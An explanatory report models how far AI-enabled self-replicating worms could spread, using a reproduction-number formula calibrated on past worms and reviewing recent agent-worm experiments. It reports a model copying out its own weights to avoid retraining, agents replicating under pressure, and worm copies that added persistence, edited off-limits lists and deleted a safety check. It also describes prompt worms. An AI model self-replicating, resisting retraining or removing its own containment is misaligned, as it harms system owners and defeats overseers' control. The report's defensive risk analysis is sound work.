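# The real-world spread potential of AI-enabled self-replicating malware

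## What AI-enabled self-replicating malware is

AI-enabled self-replicating malware is malicious software that copies itself from one computer or account to another and depends on a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) for at least one step of its spread. Self-replicating programs called computer worms have been widely known since 1988. In 2024 researchers demonstrated a worm that spreads through AI assistants, and in May and June 2026 two groups published worms that use a language model to plan their break-ins. All of these worms worked in test settings, but it is much harder to determine how far they would spread among real people's computers.

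### The four stages of a worm

The IADC Lexicon's *Worm* entry reproduces a US national-security glossary's definition of a worm as a "self-replicating, self-propagating, self-contained program" that spreads over networks. This is slightly too narrow for AI-enabled worms, since some are text rather than programs and some rely on a model running elsewhere. Defining a worm more broadly, as malware that copies itself from one machine or account to another without a person directing each step, covers all the cases. A person may still play a part, for instance by opening an attachment.

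*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) sorts worms by how they discover targets, how they travel and how they start running on arrival. Counting the break-in separately gives four stages. The worm first has to find a target, which it may do by trying network addresses at random, working from a list, or reading the addresses of other machines off the one it already occupies. It then has to get in, usually through a flaw in software the target is running, but sometimes by fooling a person. Next it has to put a copy of itself on the target, and finally the copy has to start running. This last stage makes a large difference to speed. A worm that waits for a user to open a file is slowest, while one that breaks into an always-on service can start running at once. A worm may also carry a payload, which does something else such as encrypting files or sending spam, but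 the payload matters much less for spread. Weaver and colleagues point out that a bug in the payload leaves a worm able to spread, whereas a bug in the propagation code usually stops it.

WannaCry went through these stages mechanically. It struck on 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into its effect on the National Health Service (NHS). Microsoft (2017) reported during the outbreak that each infected machine looked for other Windows machines on its local network and at random internet addresses, then sent them a specially crafted message that exploited a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service. Where the flaw was present, the worm installed itself, encrypted the owner's files for ransom and looked for more machines. Ransomware usually spreads slowly because it relies on users to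 download and run it, but WannaCry could spread without their help once it was inside a network.

The worm's spread depended on that one flaw, for which Microsoft had published a patch (a correction to the software) on 14 March, 59 days earlier. On a patched machine the crafted message had no effect, and the worm could not work out another way in. The National Audit Office reported that every NHS organisation WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported Windows, although the health service's IT body had sent out critical alerts in March and April. Better management of internet-facing firewalls, which filter traffic coming into a network, would have protected even the organisations that had not patched. Both remedies reduce what can be called the vulnerable share, the fraction of machines a worm tries that it can both reach and break into. A firewall does this by putting machines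 out of reach, and a patch by blocking that particular method of breaking in.

A kill switch halted WannaCry on the evening of 12 May. Each copy first tried to contact a particular web address and shut down if the connection succeeded, and a security researcher registered the address. The patch protected only the machines that had it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that patching a worm's finite set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. This is right for any given machine that gets the patch, but as a history of WannaCry it omits the researcher's role and the many organisations that had not installed the patch after two months.

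### The model and the software around it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it. It learns to do this by training on a very large amount of writing, including computer code. Training produces a file of numbers called parameters or weights. Running the model means doing arithmetic with those numbers for every word of output, usually on a graphics processor (GPU).

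Who controls an AI model matters a good deal for malware. The main models of OpenAI and Anthropic run on the companies' own servers, so the companies can watch for abuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes in its glossary that users can then run and modify the model without restriction. Its maker cannot switch it off. Makers also train models to refuse certain requests, such as a request to attack somebody's computer. This training is one of the few safeguards that remain in a downloaded model, but it is weak because anyone who has the parameters can train the refusals away.

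A model by itself only returns text. An agent is a model that software has connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and that works in a loop, taking a step, looking at the result and choosing the next step based on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a system as an agent only if it has such a loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model, while *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes the scaffold from the harness. The distinction doesn't matter for worms, so "harness" here means all the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps.

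Harnesses are ordinary products that programmers use every day. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research study, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran open-weight models in general-purpose coding harnesses with no tuning for the task, and some of the models still broke into test machines and set up copies of themselves there.

### Three jobs for a model in a worm

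An agent worm uses a language model to choose and carry out the attack on each new machine. The model examines the target, devises an attack on the spot, and tries something else if that fails. The worm that Guan and colleagues built at the University of Toronto, with partners elsewhere, works this way. WannaCry, by contrast, used an attack written in advance. Patching helps less against an agent worm because a patch closes one route, and the agent may find another through a misconfigured server.

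This flexibility makes a worm much larger if it carries its own model. WannaCry was a few megabytes, while the largest open-weight model that Air and colleagues tested has about 119 gigabytes of weights. The target machine also needs hardware that can run them. An agent worm that copies a model's weights, and the software to run them, onto the machines it takes over can be called a weight-based replicator. A worm can instead copy only the harness and have each new copy query a model running elsewhere. This makes it far smaller, but it can't use the model if someone cuts the connection.

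A model can also be the target of infection. Many AI assistants read incoming mail and shared documents, then draft replies or take actions. Their owner's instructions and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model does not reliably distinguish them. A prompt worm is a text or image that makes an AI assistant pass it on to other assistants. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated one, Morris II, in 2024. A prompt worm goes through the same four stages in a different form. The owner's correspondence supplies the targets, the next assistant lets the text in by reading it, the outgoing message is the copy, and the copy starts working when that assistant acts on it. The worm runs on models the victims already pay for, so it doesn't need to copy model weights or have its own GPU. It needs assistants that act on incoming text without checking with anyone.

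The simplest design is an ordinary worm that calls a model for one task. The worm may break in the same way every time, as WannaCry did, while a model writes the email that tempts the next user or rewrites the worm's code so that scanners don't recognise it. The model must contribute to the spread for the worm to count as AI-enabled in the sense above, so a worm that used a model only to sort stolen files would not qualify. Patching the flaw that the worm exploits works as well as it did against WannaCry in 2017. If the model belongs to a commercial provider, closing the account stops that one task but perhaps leaves the rest of the worm running.

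### Capability, propensity and who starts it

People wrote and released WannaCry, but an AI agent could also copy itself on its own initiative. Air and colleagues treat these as two threat models, deliberate deployment by people and rogue agents. They also split self-replication into capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) and propensity (whether it tries without being told to). Their experiment measured only capability, because the prompt told the agent to break in and make a copy.

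A criminal needs only a model capable of self-replication, because the criminal can instruct it to spread. A rogue agent needs both the capability and the inclination to spread without being told to. If it runs on a closed model, it must also copy its own weights off its developer's servers or build a substitute.

There is evidence on whether AI agents are inclined to replicate themselves, but its meaning depends on what each test counts as replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent manages a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines under common management software. The instructions don't mention replication, and the testers watch whether the agent decides to copy itself when load is heavy or resources run short. The 2026 edition adds a scenario in which an automated process keeps scaling down the agent's services.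 It defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica, with weights, code and runtime, onto other machines without human supervision. An agent that starts a second copy on a cluster it already manages, because the first cannot keep up with demand, meets this definition, although cluster software routinely does roughly the same thing. Zhang and colleagues (2025), whom Air and colleagues cite, found that over half of the models they tested attempted replication under this sort of operational pressure. Because replication in this sense doesn't require breaking into any machine, the finding is weaker evidence about worms than it sounds.

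The other findings that Air and colleagues collect point to specific triggers. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although measured capability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. That report predates the 2026 models, so it doesn't show how newer agents would behave. Still, there is direct evidence that models are capable of self-replication, while the evidence that they are inclined to do it depends heavily on the situation testers construct. In the near term, the evidence better supports concern about a worm that a person launches than about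 one that an AI starts on its own.

### Why a worm that works may still die out

One run in the Palisade study began with one prompt to one agent on a rented machine in Canada. Over 2 hours and 41 minutes, the agent and its successors broke into machines in the United States, then Finland, then India, each time copying the model over, starting it and giving it the original prompt. Each copying step from an infected machine to the next is a hop, and copies the same number of hops from the first machine form a generation. The run shows that a chain of three hops is possible, but the study's larger set of runs is more informative about how often one would happen.

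Air and colleagues made 124 attempts at the first hop with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model refused in 77 of them. In the other 47, it gained full control of the target 64% of the time, located the model files to copy 26% of the time, and produced a working copy 19% of the time. The largest drop came during the copying stage, after the break-in had succeeded. The rate of working copies was 9% at the second hop, which involved a different flaw, and 6% at the third.

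Whether such success rates lead to an outbreak depends on how many attempts each copy gets. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new working copies that one copy produces before someone removes it. Spread continues only if R stays above 1. At a success rate of 19%, a copy with time to attack twenty such targets would produce nearly four new copies on average. A copy that gets only two attempts would produce fewer than one, so the worm would die out.

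The test targets were also easier to attack than real ones. Each had a single flaw that was easy to exploit, none of the usual defensive layers, and login details stored where, as Air and colleagues acknowledge, real web applications rarely keep them. The researchers had also made sure that every target had a GPU able to run the model. They reply that hacking skill is advancing independently, and that their contribution is the copying that follows a break-in. That is a fair reply, but nobody sets up these conditions for a worm in the wild, meaning on real systems whose owners did not agree to a test. Even a very successful worm can infect only the machines that are vulnerable to it. Code Red, in 2001, took over about 360,000 of an estimated 10 million machines running the same web-server software, and Weaver and colleagues thought it possible that these were all the vulnerable machines it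 could reach from the public internet.

Whether AI-enabled malware can spread outside controlled tests depends on several quantities that researchers can measure separately: how often the model breaks in and finishes the copy, how often it refuses, how many of the machines within reach are vulnerable, how many of the machines it lands on can run it, and how quickly people notice and remove it. Together these determine R, the average number of new machines that each infected machine infects. Any one of them can be enough to keep R below 1, even if the others favor spread.

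## How to calculate whether a worm will spread

Four quantities are enough for a first estimate of the reproduction number R. Suppose each copy of a worm tries *a* machines per day, a fraction *v* of those machines is vulnerable, and an attempt on a vulnerable machine yields a working copy with probability *p*. Each copy then makes *a·v·p* new copies per day on average. If a copy lasts *T* days on average before someone removes it, the number of copies it makes in its lifetime is

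R = *a · v · p · T*

A second formula gives the speed. Each day the worm gains *a·v·p* new copies for every copy it already has, and it loses a fraction 1/*T* of them. Its early growth rate is therefore

*r* = *a · v · p* − 1/*T*

and the time it takes to double is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by *r*. The growth rate is positive exactly when R is above 1, so the two formulas always agree on whether a worm spreads. They can differ a lot on how quickly. A worm whose copies each last one day and make two others has the same R as one whose copies last ten days and make two others, but it grows ten times as fast.

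### A worked example

Take a worm that tries 10 machines a day, succeeds on 40% of the vulnerable ones, and lasts 10 days per copy. These values are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. The outcome then depends on the vulnerable share:

| Vulnerable share | R | Growth per day | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | −2% | Halves about every 35 days |
| 2.5% | 1 | 0 | Holds steady on average |
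| 5% | 2 | +10% | Doubles about every 7 days |
| 10% | 4 | +30% | Doubles about every 2.3 days |

The worm in the first row still infects some machines before it dies out. One copy makes 0.8 others on average, those make 0.64, and so on, which adds up to five machines including the first. Somebody who planted it on 1,000 machines would reach about 5,000 in total. For a given R below 1, the average size of an outbreak is proportional to the number of machines it started on.

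R is the product of the four quantities, so halving any one of them halves R. In the 5% case, either patching half of the vulnerable machines or finding each copy in five days instead of ten brings R down to 1. But the worm's speed depends on which quantity is halved. In the 10% case, either measure brings R down to 2, but the worm doubles every 7 days after the patching and every 3.5 days after the faster clean-up.

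### Why growth slows

As a worm spreads, more and more of its attempts land on machines it already occupies. If *i* is the share of vulnerable machines that it has infected, only the remaining 1 − *i* can still yield a new copy, so each copy makes *a·v·p*·(1 − *i*) others per day. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, used this to model the Code Red worm of July 2001. Writing *K* for *a·v·p*, their equation is

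d*i*/d*t* = *K · i ·* (1 − *i*)

The solution is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. The worm spreads exponentially at first, infects the most new machines per hour when half of the vulnerable ones are infected, and slows as the infected share approaches 100%.

This version assumes no removal, so an infected machine stays infected. That is reasonable for a worm that finishes within hours. A slower worm stops growing earlier, when each copy makes only one successor in its lifetime. This happens when the infected share of vulnerable machines reaches 1 − 1/R, or half if R is 2.

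The next stage depends on whether cleaned machines can be infected again. If they can, the number of infected machines stays at that level because new infections balance removals. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of worms that pass between AI assistants, uses this version of the model. If the clean-up includes a patch, the outbreak eventually ends, but machines infected at the peak keep infecting others for a while. With R at 2, the worm reaches about 80% of the vulnerable machines in total. In a network with 500 vulnerable machines, the worm would therefore either keep 250 infected at a time or infect about 400 before dying out.

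### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software. Its first version, which appeared around 12 July 2001, barely spread. Each copy was supposed to try random internet addresses, but a programming mistake made all copies work through the same lists, so they kept returning to machines that were already infected or not vulnerable. A corrected version appeared on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in less than 14 hours, with over 2,000 new ones per minute at the peak. The two versions used the same attack on the same population. So *a* should count only each copy's attempts on machines that no copy has tried before.

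Staniford and colleagues fitted their curve to the probes that arrived at one site and got a *K* of about 1.8 per hour. This means that early in the outbreak, each infected server infected about 1.8 others per hour, and the number of copies doubled about every 23 minutes. At that rate, a copy that ran for just five hours would have made about nine others, which puts R far above 1.

This figure can be checked by calculating *K* from the worm's speed and the number of vulnerable machines. The slides of *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* give Code Red's speed as about 6 attempts per second per copy, or roughly 22,000 an hour. The internet has about 4.3 billion addresses of the kind Code Red tried, so with 359,000 vulnerable machines, about one attempt in 12,000 would succeed. Each copy would therefore cause about 1.8 new infections per hour, which matches the fitted value.

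The agreement is probably a bit lucky. Moore, Shannon and claffy observed about 11 probes per second, which would give 3.3 infections per hour. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes, or about 1.1 infections per hour. The timing of the outbreak fits the rate of 1.8 per hour better than this slower one. At 1.8 per hour, a single copy needs about seven hours to reach half of the vulnerable machines, which is roughly the gap between the start of the outbreak, around 10:00 UTC, and the midpoint of the fitted curve, just before 17:00. With a 37-minute doubling time, the worm would have had to start on about 150 machines at once. Still, estimates for one of the best-observed worms differ by a factor of three, and there is no reason to expect better precision for a worm that hasn't been released.

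Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its author had programmed it to. It had been slowing for some hours by then, and Staniford and colleagues concluded that it had found most of the servers it was going to find. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, attribute the gap between the data and the top of the curve to the programmed stop and to owners who repaired or isolated machines during the day.

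Infected machines with wrong clocks kept the worm alive, and it started spreading again on 1 August, this time with a fitted *K* of only 0.7. Since the code was the same, Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40% of its earlier level. Moore, Shannon and claffy measured a smaller fall. They probed 10,000 of the originally infected addresses every day and found that only 32% of the machines had the patch when the worm came back. That would have lowered *K* to about 1.2, so something else must also have slowed the worm, perhaps filtering by internet providers. The patched share rose by 1.5% a day in late July despite heavy news coverage, and it went from 32% to 64% only after the worm had returned. The vulnerable share therefore depends partly on how far the worm spreads, which the simple formula ignores.

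Slammer, which spread in January 2003, is the extreme case of a high *a*. It attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software with a single small packet of data and, unlike Code Red, did not wait for an answer from each address before trying the next. Moore, Paxson and colleagues measured an average of about 4,000 attempts per second per copy in the early phase. At least 75,000 machines were vulnerable, or about one address in 57,000, which gives a predicted doubling time of 10 seconds. Their report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), gives a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds. The two would match if about 88,000 machines were vulnerable, which is plausible because 75,000 is a minimum.

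Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. It followed the model for only about the first 40 seconds, after which the copies began to compete for network capacity and *a* fell. Within an hour many sites were blocking its traffic, which relieved the congestion but saved few machines because Slammer had already infected almost everything it could. Slammer probably infected fewer machines than Code Red, although it spread about a hundred times faster. Once R is well above 1, a higher value adds little to the size of an outbreak.

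### Mirai and Conficker

In both of these outbreaks people removed the malware while it was still spreading, so *T* matters more.

Starting in August 2016, Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying factory-set passwords. It was worm-like rather than a pure worm, because infected devices looked for victims and reported them to a server, and a separate program then installed the malware. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports 64,500 infected devices after 20 hours and a doubling time of about 75 minutes.

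That figure is misleading. It is what steady doubling from a single device over 20 hours would give, but the study also reports 11,000 infections in the first 10 minutes. Mirai then took the rest of the 20 hours to grow sixfold, a doubling time of nearly eight hours. The study mentions the limited speed of a central installer as one possible reason for the modest growth. If that is the reason, more infected devices would not have meant proportionally faster spread, and the exponential formula would not apply.

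Mirai then levelled off at 200,000–300,000 devices in September. Restarting a device removed the malware but left the password unchanged, so the device could be reinfected, as in the version of the model where infections balance removals. In late November, a variant that exploited a flaw in home routers pushed the total to a peak of 600,000. The variant raised *v* because it could infect devices that the passwords could not. By the end of February 2017, the total had fallen to about 100,000. Deutsche Telekom had patched its customers' routers soon after the attack, and a few networks had lost nearly all their infections. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%, which suggests that the operator intervened.

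Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, shows how long an outbreak can last after its authors have given up on it. Microsoft had already published a patch, but a third of all machines still lacked it in January 2009. Researchers and companies soon took over most of the web addresses the worm used to contact its authors, which cut the authors off from most of the infected machines. Conficker still spread because its copies did not need instructions to do so. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* reported well over 6 million infected systems in April 2010.

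Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, followed the worm in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Their data start too late to estimate the early growth rate well. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, when the worm had apparently run out of vulnerable machines, and then fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, infections halve about every year and a half. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. The researchers found no visible effect from national programmes to help users clean their computers, and clean-up seemed even slower than the replacement of Windows XP machines.

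Asghari and colleagues tried standard epidemic models on these data and decided against them. The models have constant rates, which is implausible over six years, and the simplest model with removal leaves out reinfection, which was a serious problem for companies. For some countries, several different combinations of parameters also fitted equally well. The formulas above have the same problem. A growth rate of 10% per day could come from copies that each make 0.2 new copies a day and last 10 days (R = 2), or from copies that each make 0.15 a day and last 20 days (R = 3). Finding R therefore requires a separate measurement of how long copies last.

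Counting infections is also hard because many internet providers regularly change their customers' addresses, so one machine can show up as several. Moore, Shannon and claffy saw Code Red coming from two million addresses in the first half of August 2001, but at most 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. A worm's reported total may therefore be about ten times too high.

### Where the model misleads

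The logistic curve is right only if every infected machine is equally likely to reach every vulnerable one. Staniford and colleagues point out that firewalls break this condition. Worms that mostly target nearby machines also break it. In August 2001, Code Red II aimed seven of every eight attempts at addresses similar to the infected machine's. Infections can also be concentrated for other reasons. For example, ten network operators accounted for 44% of Mirai infections.

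When mixing is uneven, a single average R can be badly wrong. Suppose the worm in the worked example gets into a company where 20% of the machines it tries are vulnerable, compared with 0.1% on the open internet. Its R is 8 inside the company and 0.04 outside, so it would spread widely within the company and then probably stop at the edge. An average R would be too low for the company and too high for the open internet.

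R is an average, so a worm with an R above 1 can still die out if its first few copies happen to spread less than average. If R is 2 and each copy has the same chance of being found every day, a worm that starts from a single copy has a 50% chance of dying out (the general formula is 1/R). If every copy instead lasts exactly 10 days, the chance is about 20%. The chance falls quickly with more starting copies, from 50% with one copy to about 3% with five. *AgentWorm* states that any R above 1 "guarantees" an outbreak, which is too strong, at least for a worm released on one machine. Famous worms are also a biased sample, because a worm with a modest R that died out on its first day would have left little trace. Calibrating on Code Red and Slammer therefore gives little information about how often a new worm takes off.

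The calculation is also harder for agent worms, because their *v* and *p* can change while they spread. For a worm with a fixed method, *v* mostly falls as people install patches, unless somebody releases a new version, as happened with Mirai. The agent worm that Guan and colleagues built has no fixed method. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the worm used public security advisories to exploit three flaws that became known only after its model's training had ended. A newly published flaw could therefore raise *v* during an outbreak, before most owners have patched it. Air and colleagues expect AI to help worms stay on machines while defenders try to remove them, which would lengthen *T*, but their test targets were undefended, so the tests cannot measure by how much.

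But agent worms are slow. Each hop in the Palisade experiment took nearly an hour, while one copy of Code Red tried over 20,000 addresses in an hour. With so few attempts, an agent worm can have an R above 1 only if a much larger share of them succeeds, so it must choose its targets well or spread inside networks where many machines are vulnerable. An estimate of R for such a worm should name the network and date it applies to, since the same worm could have a different R elsewhere or a month later.

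## A worm that plans its own attacks: the Toronto experiment

Guan and colleagues built an agent worm and measured several of the quantities in these formulas, although only for one artificial network. They posted their paper on 2 June 2026. In each run, they released one copy of the worm into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines and let it run for seven days without steering it. Over 15 runs, the worm on average gained control of 23 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.

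### The network and the model

The network imitated a company's, with 20 Linux servers and workstations, five Linux machines designated as having a GPU, four Windows machines, and four small devices such as a camera and a printer. Guan and colleagues planted at least one weakness in every machine, choosing from public catalogues of weaknesses and attack methods. Some were published software flaws, including the Windows file-sharing flaw that WannaCry used, and others were common mistakes such as default passwords and services that required no login. The worm did not have to discover any flaw unknown to the security community, which is much harder.

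The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, which the researchers do not name because they want to avoid helping anyone rebuild the worm. They did not retrain the model, but they used a compressed version that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The worm started without information about the network's layout or weaknesses, although the researchers supplied a login for at least two of the machines.

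The researchers counted a break-in only if the worm gained administrator control, which is more than it needs to copy itself. This probably lowers the measured rate only a little, since they list just 20 attempts in which the worm got into a machine but failed to become administrator. Copies of the worm could edit their own code, including the part that recorded their progress, so the researchers also inspected the machines from outside. This makes the counts more reliable than the worm's own logs.

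### How many attempts fail at each stage

An attempt is one copy of the worm working on one machine until it succeeds or gives up. The 15 runs produced 954 attempts.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Successes | Success rate at this stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the weakness | 954 | 785 | 82% | 82% |
| Gain administrator control | 785 | 346 | 44% | 36% |
| Start a working copy | 346 | 306 | 88% | 32% |

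Guan and colleagues describe the 44% as a success rate over all attempts, but according to the counts in their flow chart, it applies only to the 785 attempts that had already identified the weakness. Over all attempts, about one in three ended with a new copy of the worm.

The 82% figure is somewhat generous because the separate language model that graded the attempts passed any in which the worm's list of suspected weaknesses included the real one, even if the worm then pursued a different one. Identification failed most often because the worm's model listed typical website flaws that the machine did not have.

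More attempts fail at the break-in than at any other stage. Of the 439 attempts that identified the weakness but did not gain control, 288 (66%) failed because of malformed code or commands. In these cases the worm had identified the right weakness and chosen a suitable technique, but it made a syntax error in 165, set a tool's options wrongly in 71, and left a sequence of steps incomplete in 52. In another 108 attempts it identified the right kind of weakness but not the part of the machine that contained it. It pursued the wrong item on its list in only about 18.

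This pattern makes sense because a roughly correct plan can still work, while one misplaced quotation mark usually makes a command fail completely. Malformed code explains most failures only at the break-in stage. Across all stages, it accounts for 44% of about 650 failed attempts. This breakdown is approximate because the researchers had a language model read the logs and categorize the failures.

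Guan and colleagues expect such errors to become rarer as models improve at writing code. Even if all 288 of those attempts had succeeded, the worm would have gained control in 66% of attempts instead of 36%. This would raise *p*, and therefore R, by a factor of about 1.8. R would rise by more if the better model also worked faster.

Success varied by type of target. Averaged over machines, the worm gained control in 68% of attempts where the main task was turning a limited Linux account into an administrator's, 39% of attempts on websites, and 25% of attempts in the Windows category. The researchers attribute the Windows result partly to training data, because most written advice on managing Windows assumes a person clicking through menus. Only four of the 33 machines ran Windows, so a company with mostly Windows desktops might be harder for this worm to attack than the test network was.

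### What the harness adds

A small model loses track of a long task. In early versions, Guan and colleagues gave the model one set of instructions and let it use its tools freely. Command output soon filled the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, and the model tried steps out of order. Their final harness divides the work into stages with one goal each, shows the model only the information relevant to the current goal, and checks that each stage has succeeded before starting the next. If the model keeps failing with one approach, the harness makes it try another.

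The harness also does most of the installation when the worm copies itself to a new machine. The model consistently made errors when it had to install the worm's software by itself, so the researchers wrote tools for the job and left the model to deal with whatever goes wrong. The 88% success rate at the copying stage is for the model and tools together, so it is weak evidence of how well the model could copy itself without the tools.

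Guan and colleagues conclude that the design of the harness, rather than the ability of the model, limits such attacks. Their evidence is thin, because they tested only one model in one harness and so can't show how much each contributed. Their analysis of failures also partly contradicts this conclusion, since they attribute the malformed code to the model's small size. The experiment does show that a model anyone can download, and that was not among the strongest available, is good enough for such attacks when skilled people build the software around it.

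That skill is a barrier for attackers, at least at first. The researchers had to solve a series of problems that made earlier versions fail, and they left most of the solutions out of the paper. Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* calls the setup "relatively straightforward", which understates the engineering. But only whoever builds the first such worm faces this barrier, because others can copy a finished harness.

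### Retries and shared passwords

In an average run, the worm identified weaknesses on 31.3 machines, gained control of 23.1 and started copies on 20.4. In two of the 15 runs, the longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* slightly overstates the results by reporting that the worm exploited 73.8% of the test network. That figure comes from the paper, but it is the share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified. The 23.1 machines it exploited were 70% of the 33 in the network. Live Science correctly reports that the worm infected 62% of the network, or 20.4 of the 33 machines.

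The worm controlled 70% of the network, although only 36% of its attempts succeeded, because its copies repeated failed attacks. The model's output varies between attempts, so a second copy may succeed where the first one failed. If each attempt had an independent 36% chance of success, a machine attacked five times would be compromised about 89% of the time.

Some machines were much harder to compromise than others, however. The worm took three of them in every run, but took two others only once each despite about 50 attempts on each. The six hardest machines accounted for 310 attempts, nearly a third of the total, but only 19 successes. The worm took the other 27 in about 80% of the runs in which they were vulnerable. So retrying works well against moderately difficult targets, but mostly wastes the worm's time on very difficult ones.

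Copies of the worm also worked together by reserving targets, so that no two attacked the same machine, and by sharing any passwords they found. Five of the machines could be entered only with a password stolen from another machine, but the worm still compromised one of these in all 15 runs. A machine's vulnerability to such a worm therefore depends partly on what is stored on its neighbours.

In one run, which Guan and colleagues excluded from their results, they had mistakenly packaged a file with administrator passwords for the whole network into the worm's code. A copy found the file and shared the passwords, and the worm spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave. Many companies have a few accounts that can manage most of their machines, so a worm that obtained the password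 to one of these accounts would not need to attack machines one by one. The episode suggests that removing most of the copies may only delay the spread if the remaining ones have working passwords.

### Flaws published after the model's training

Three of the 33 machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. One was in a program for writing and running code in a browser, and the other two let a user with a limited account on a Linux machine become its administrator. The harness supplied published information about these flaws while the worm was running. The worm gained control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), succeeding in 13 of 27 on the first flaw and 28 of 40 on the two Linux flaws.

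This is well above the 34% that the same per-machine counts give for the whole network, so recent flaws were not harder for the worm than old ones. They may have been easier because of the instructions. For the two Linux flaws, one document with public instructions was enough, and an attacker with the right code can exploit one of those flaws almost every time. The test therefore shows that the worm can apply a published method to a particular machine, but not that it can work out an attack from a brief warning that a flaw exists.

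The machines in the experiment had no internet access, only a stored selection of files that imitated it. Goldman (2026) therefore overstates the result in *A new AI-powered computer worm* by saying the researchers showed that the worm could read new advisories online in real time. A worm with a real connection could presumably fetch the same documents, and defenders cannot remove them without also depriving the people who need them to patch.

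### Speed and the reproduction number

The worm took about five days to reach half of the network. For each target, it queried the model hundreds of times to explore the machine, plan and write code. Guan and colleagues point out that this pace gives defenders more time than earlier worms did, though they expect that time to shrink as hardware and models become more efficient.

The number of infected machines rose in a nearly straight line, without the exponential start of the logistic curve, and then slowed as only difficult machines remained. The exponential start was likely missing because new copies added no computing power. All 15 runs shared a pool of 30 GPUs, which limited each run to about ten queries at a time however many machines the worm had taken.

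These runs cannot give a value for R because nobody removed any copies, and the network had only 33 machines, so the worm ran out of easy targets within days. They do allow a rough estimate of how often a copy reproduces. If the number of copies rose fairly evenly from 1 to about 21 over the seven days, an average of 11 were running. They made 20.4 new copies, so each made one about every four days. On a network like this one, R would then be above 1 if copies lasted longer than about four days before somebody removed them.

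The estimate could be too high or too low. The earliest copies must have been several times faster than the average, because the total was already rising steadily when there were few copies. But a real network would have far fewer vulnerable machines. If one machine in ten were vulnerable, and the worm spent as long on each machine that wasn't, a copy would need to last about 40 days instead of four. The worm might give up sooner on machines without an obvious weakness, but its record on the six hardest machines suggests that it can waste a lot of time on machines it is unlikely to break into.

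### What the test network left out

Every machine was vulnerable, except one that a set-up error protected in ten of the runs. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that the work was at best a laboratory demonstration "in a target-rich test environment". Guan and colleagues agree that the density of weaknesses was artificial. They say they were testing whether the worm could reason about realistic weaknesses, not whether it could find rare ones among well-protected machines. They also argue that such limits apply to their prototype, not to this type of threat. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it leaves open whether the worm would spread outside the laboratory, which depends directly on the share of machines that are vulnerable.

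The network also had no antivirus software, active firewalls or software to detect attacks. Every machine could reach every other, which the researchers call the worst case. They say that even basic segmentation, which divides a network into parts and restricts traffic between them, would substantially limit the worm. In the formula, segmentation reduces the number of machines a copy can try, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

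Trevor Horwitz, head of security at the security company TrustNet, told TechTarget that real networks are "messy", with inconsistent configurations, old systems and security tools that make spreading harder than in a demonstration. Security tools and blocked connections would slow the worm, but old systems and inconsistent configurations would probably help it, because they are the weaknesses it exploits.

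Detection is a stronger objection. Agee noted that the worm scans the network and repeats failed attacks, and that basic monitoring could flag some of this. The researchers agree that their worm is conspicuous, for example because it uses the same passwords on machine after machine. They deliberately gave it no means of hiding and warn that an attacker could use the model to devise some. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and a worm that has to avoid detection would probably spread more slowly.

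Without instructions to do so, the worm took steps that would make it harder to remove. In two runs, a copy set its machine to restart the worm if somebody stopped it. In other cases, copies edited the researchers' list of off-limits addresses or deleted a safety check that kept new copies from starting. The test network stayed isolated because the researchers had placed its controls outside the machines that the worm could reach. WannaCry's kill switch worked because every copy ran the same code and never changed it. An agent worm might remove a similar switch from its own code.

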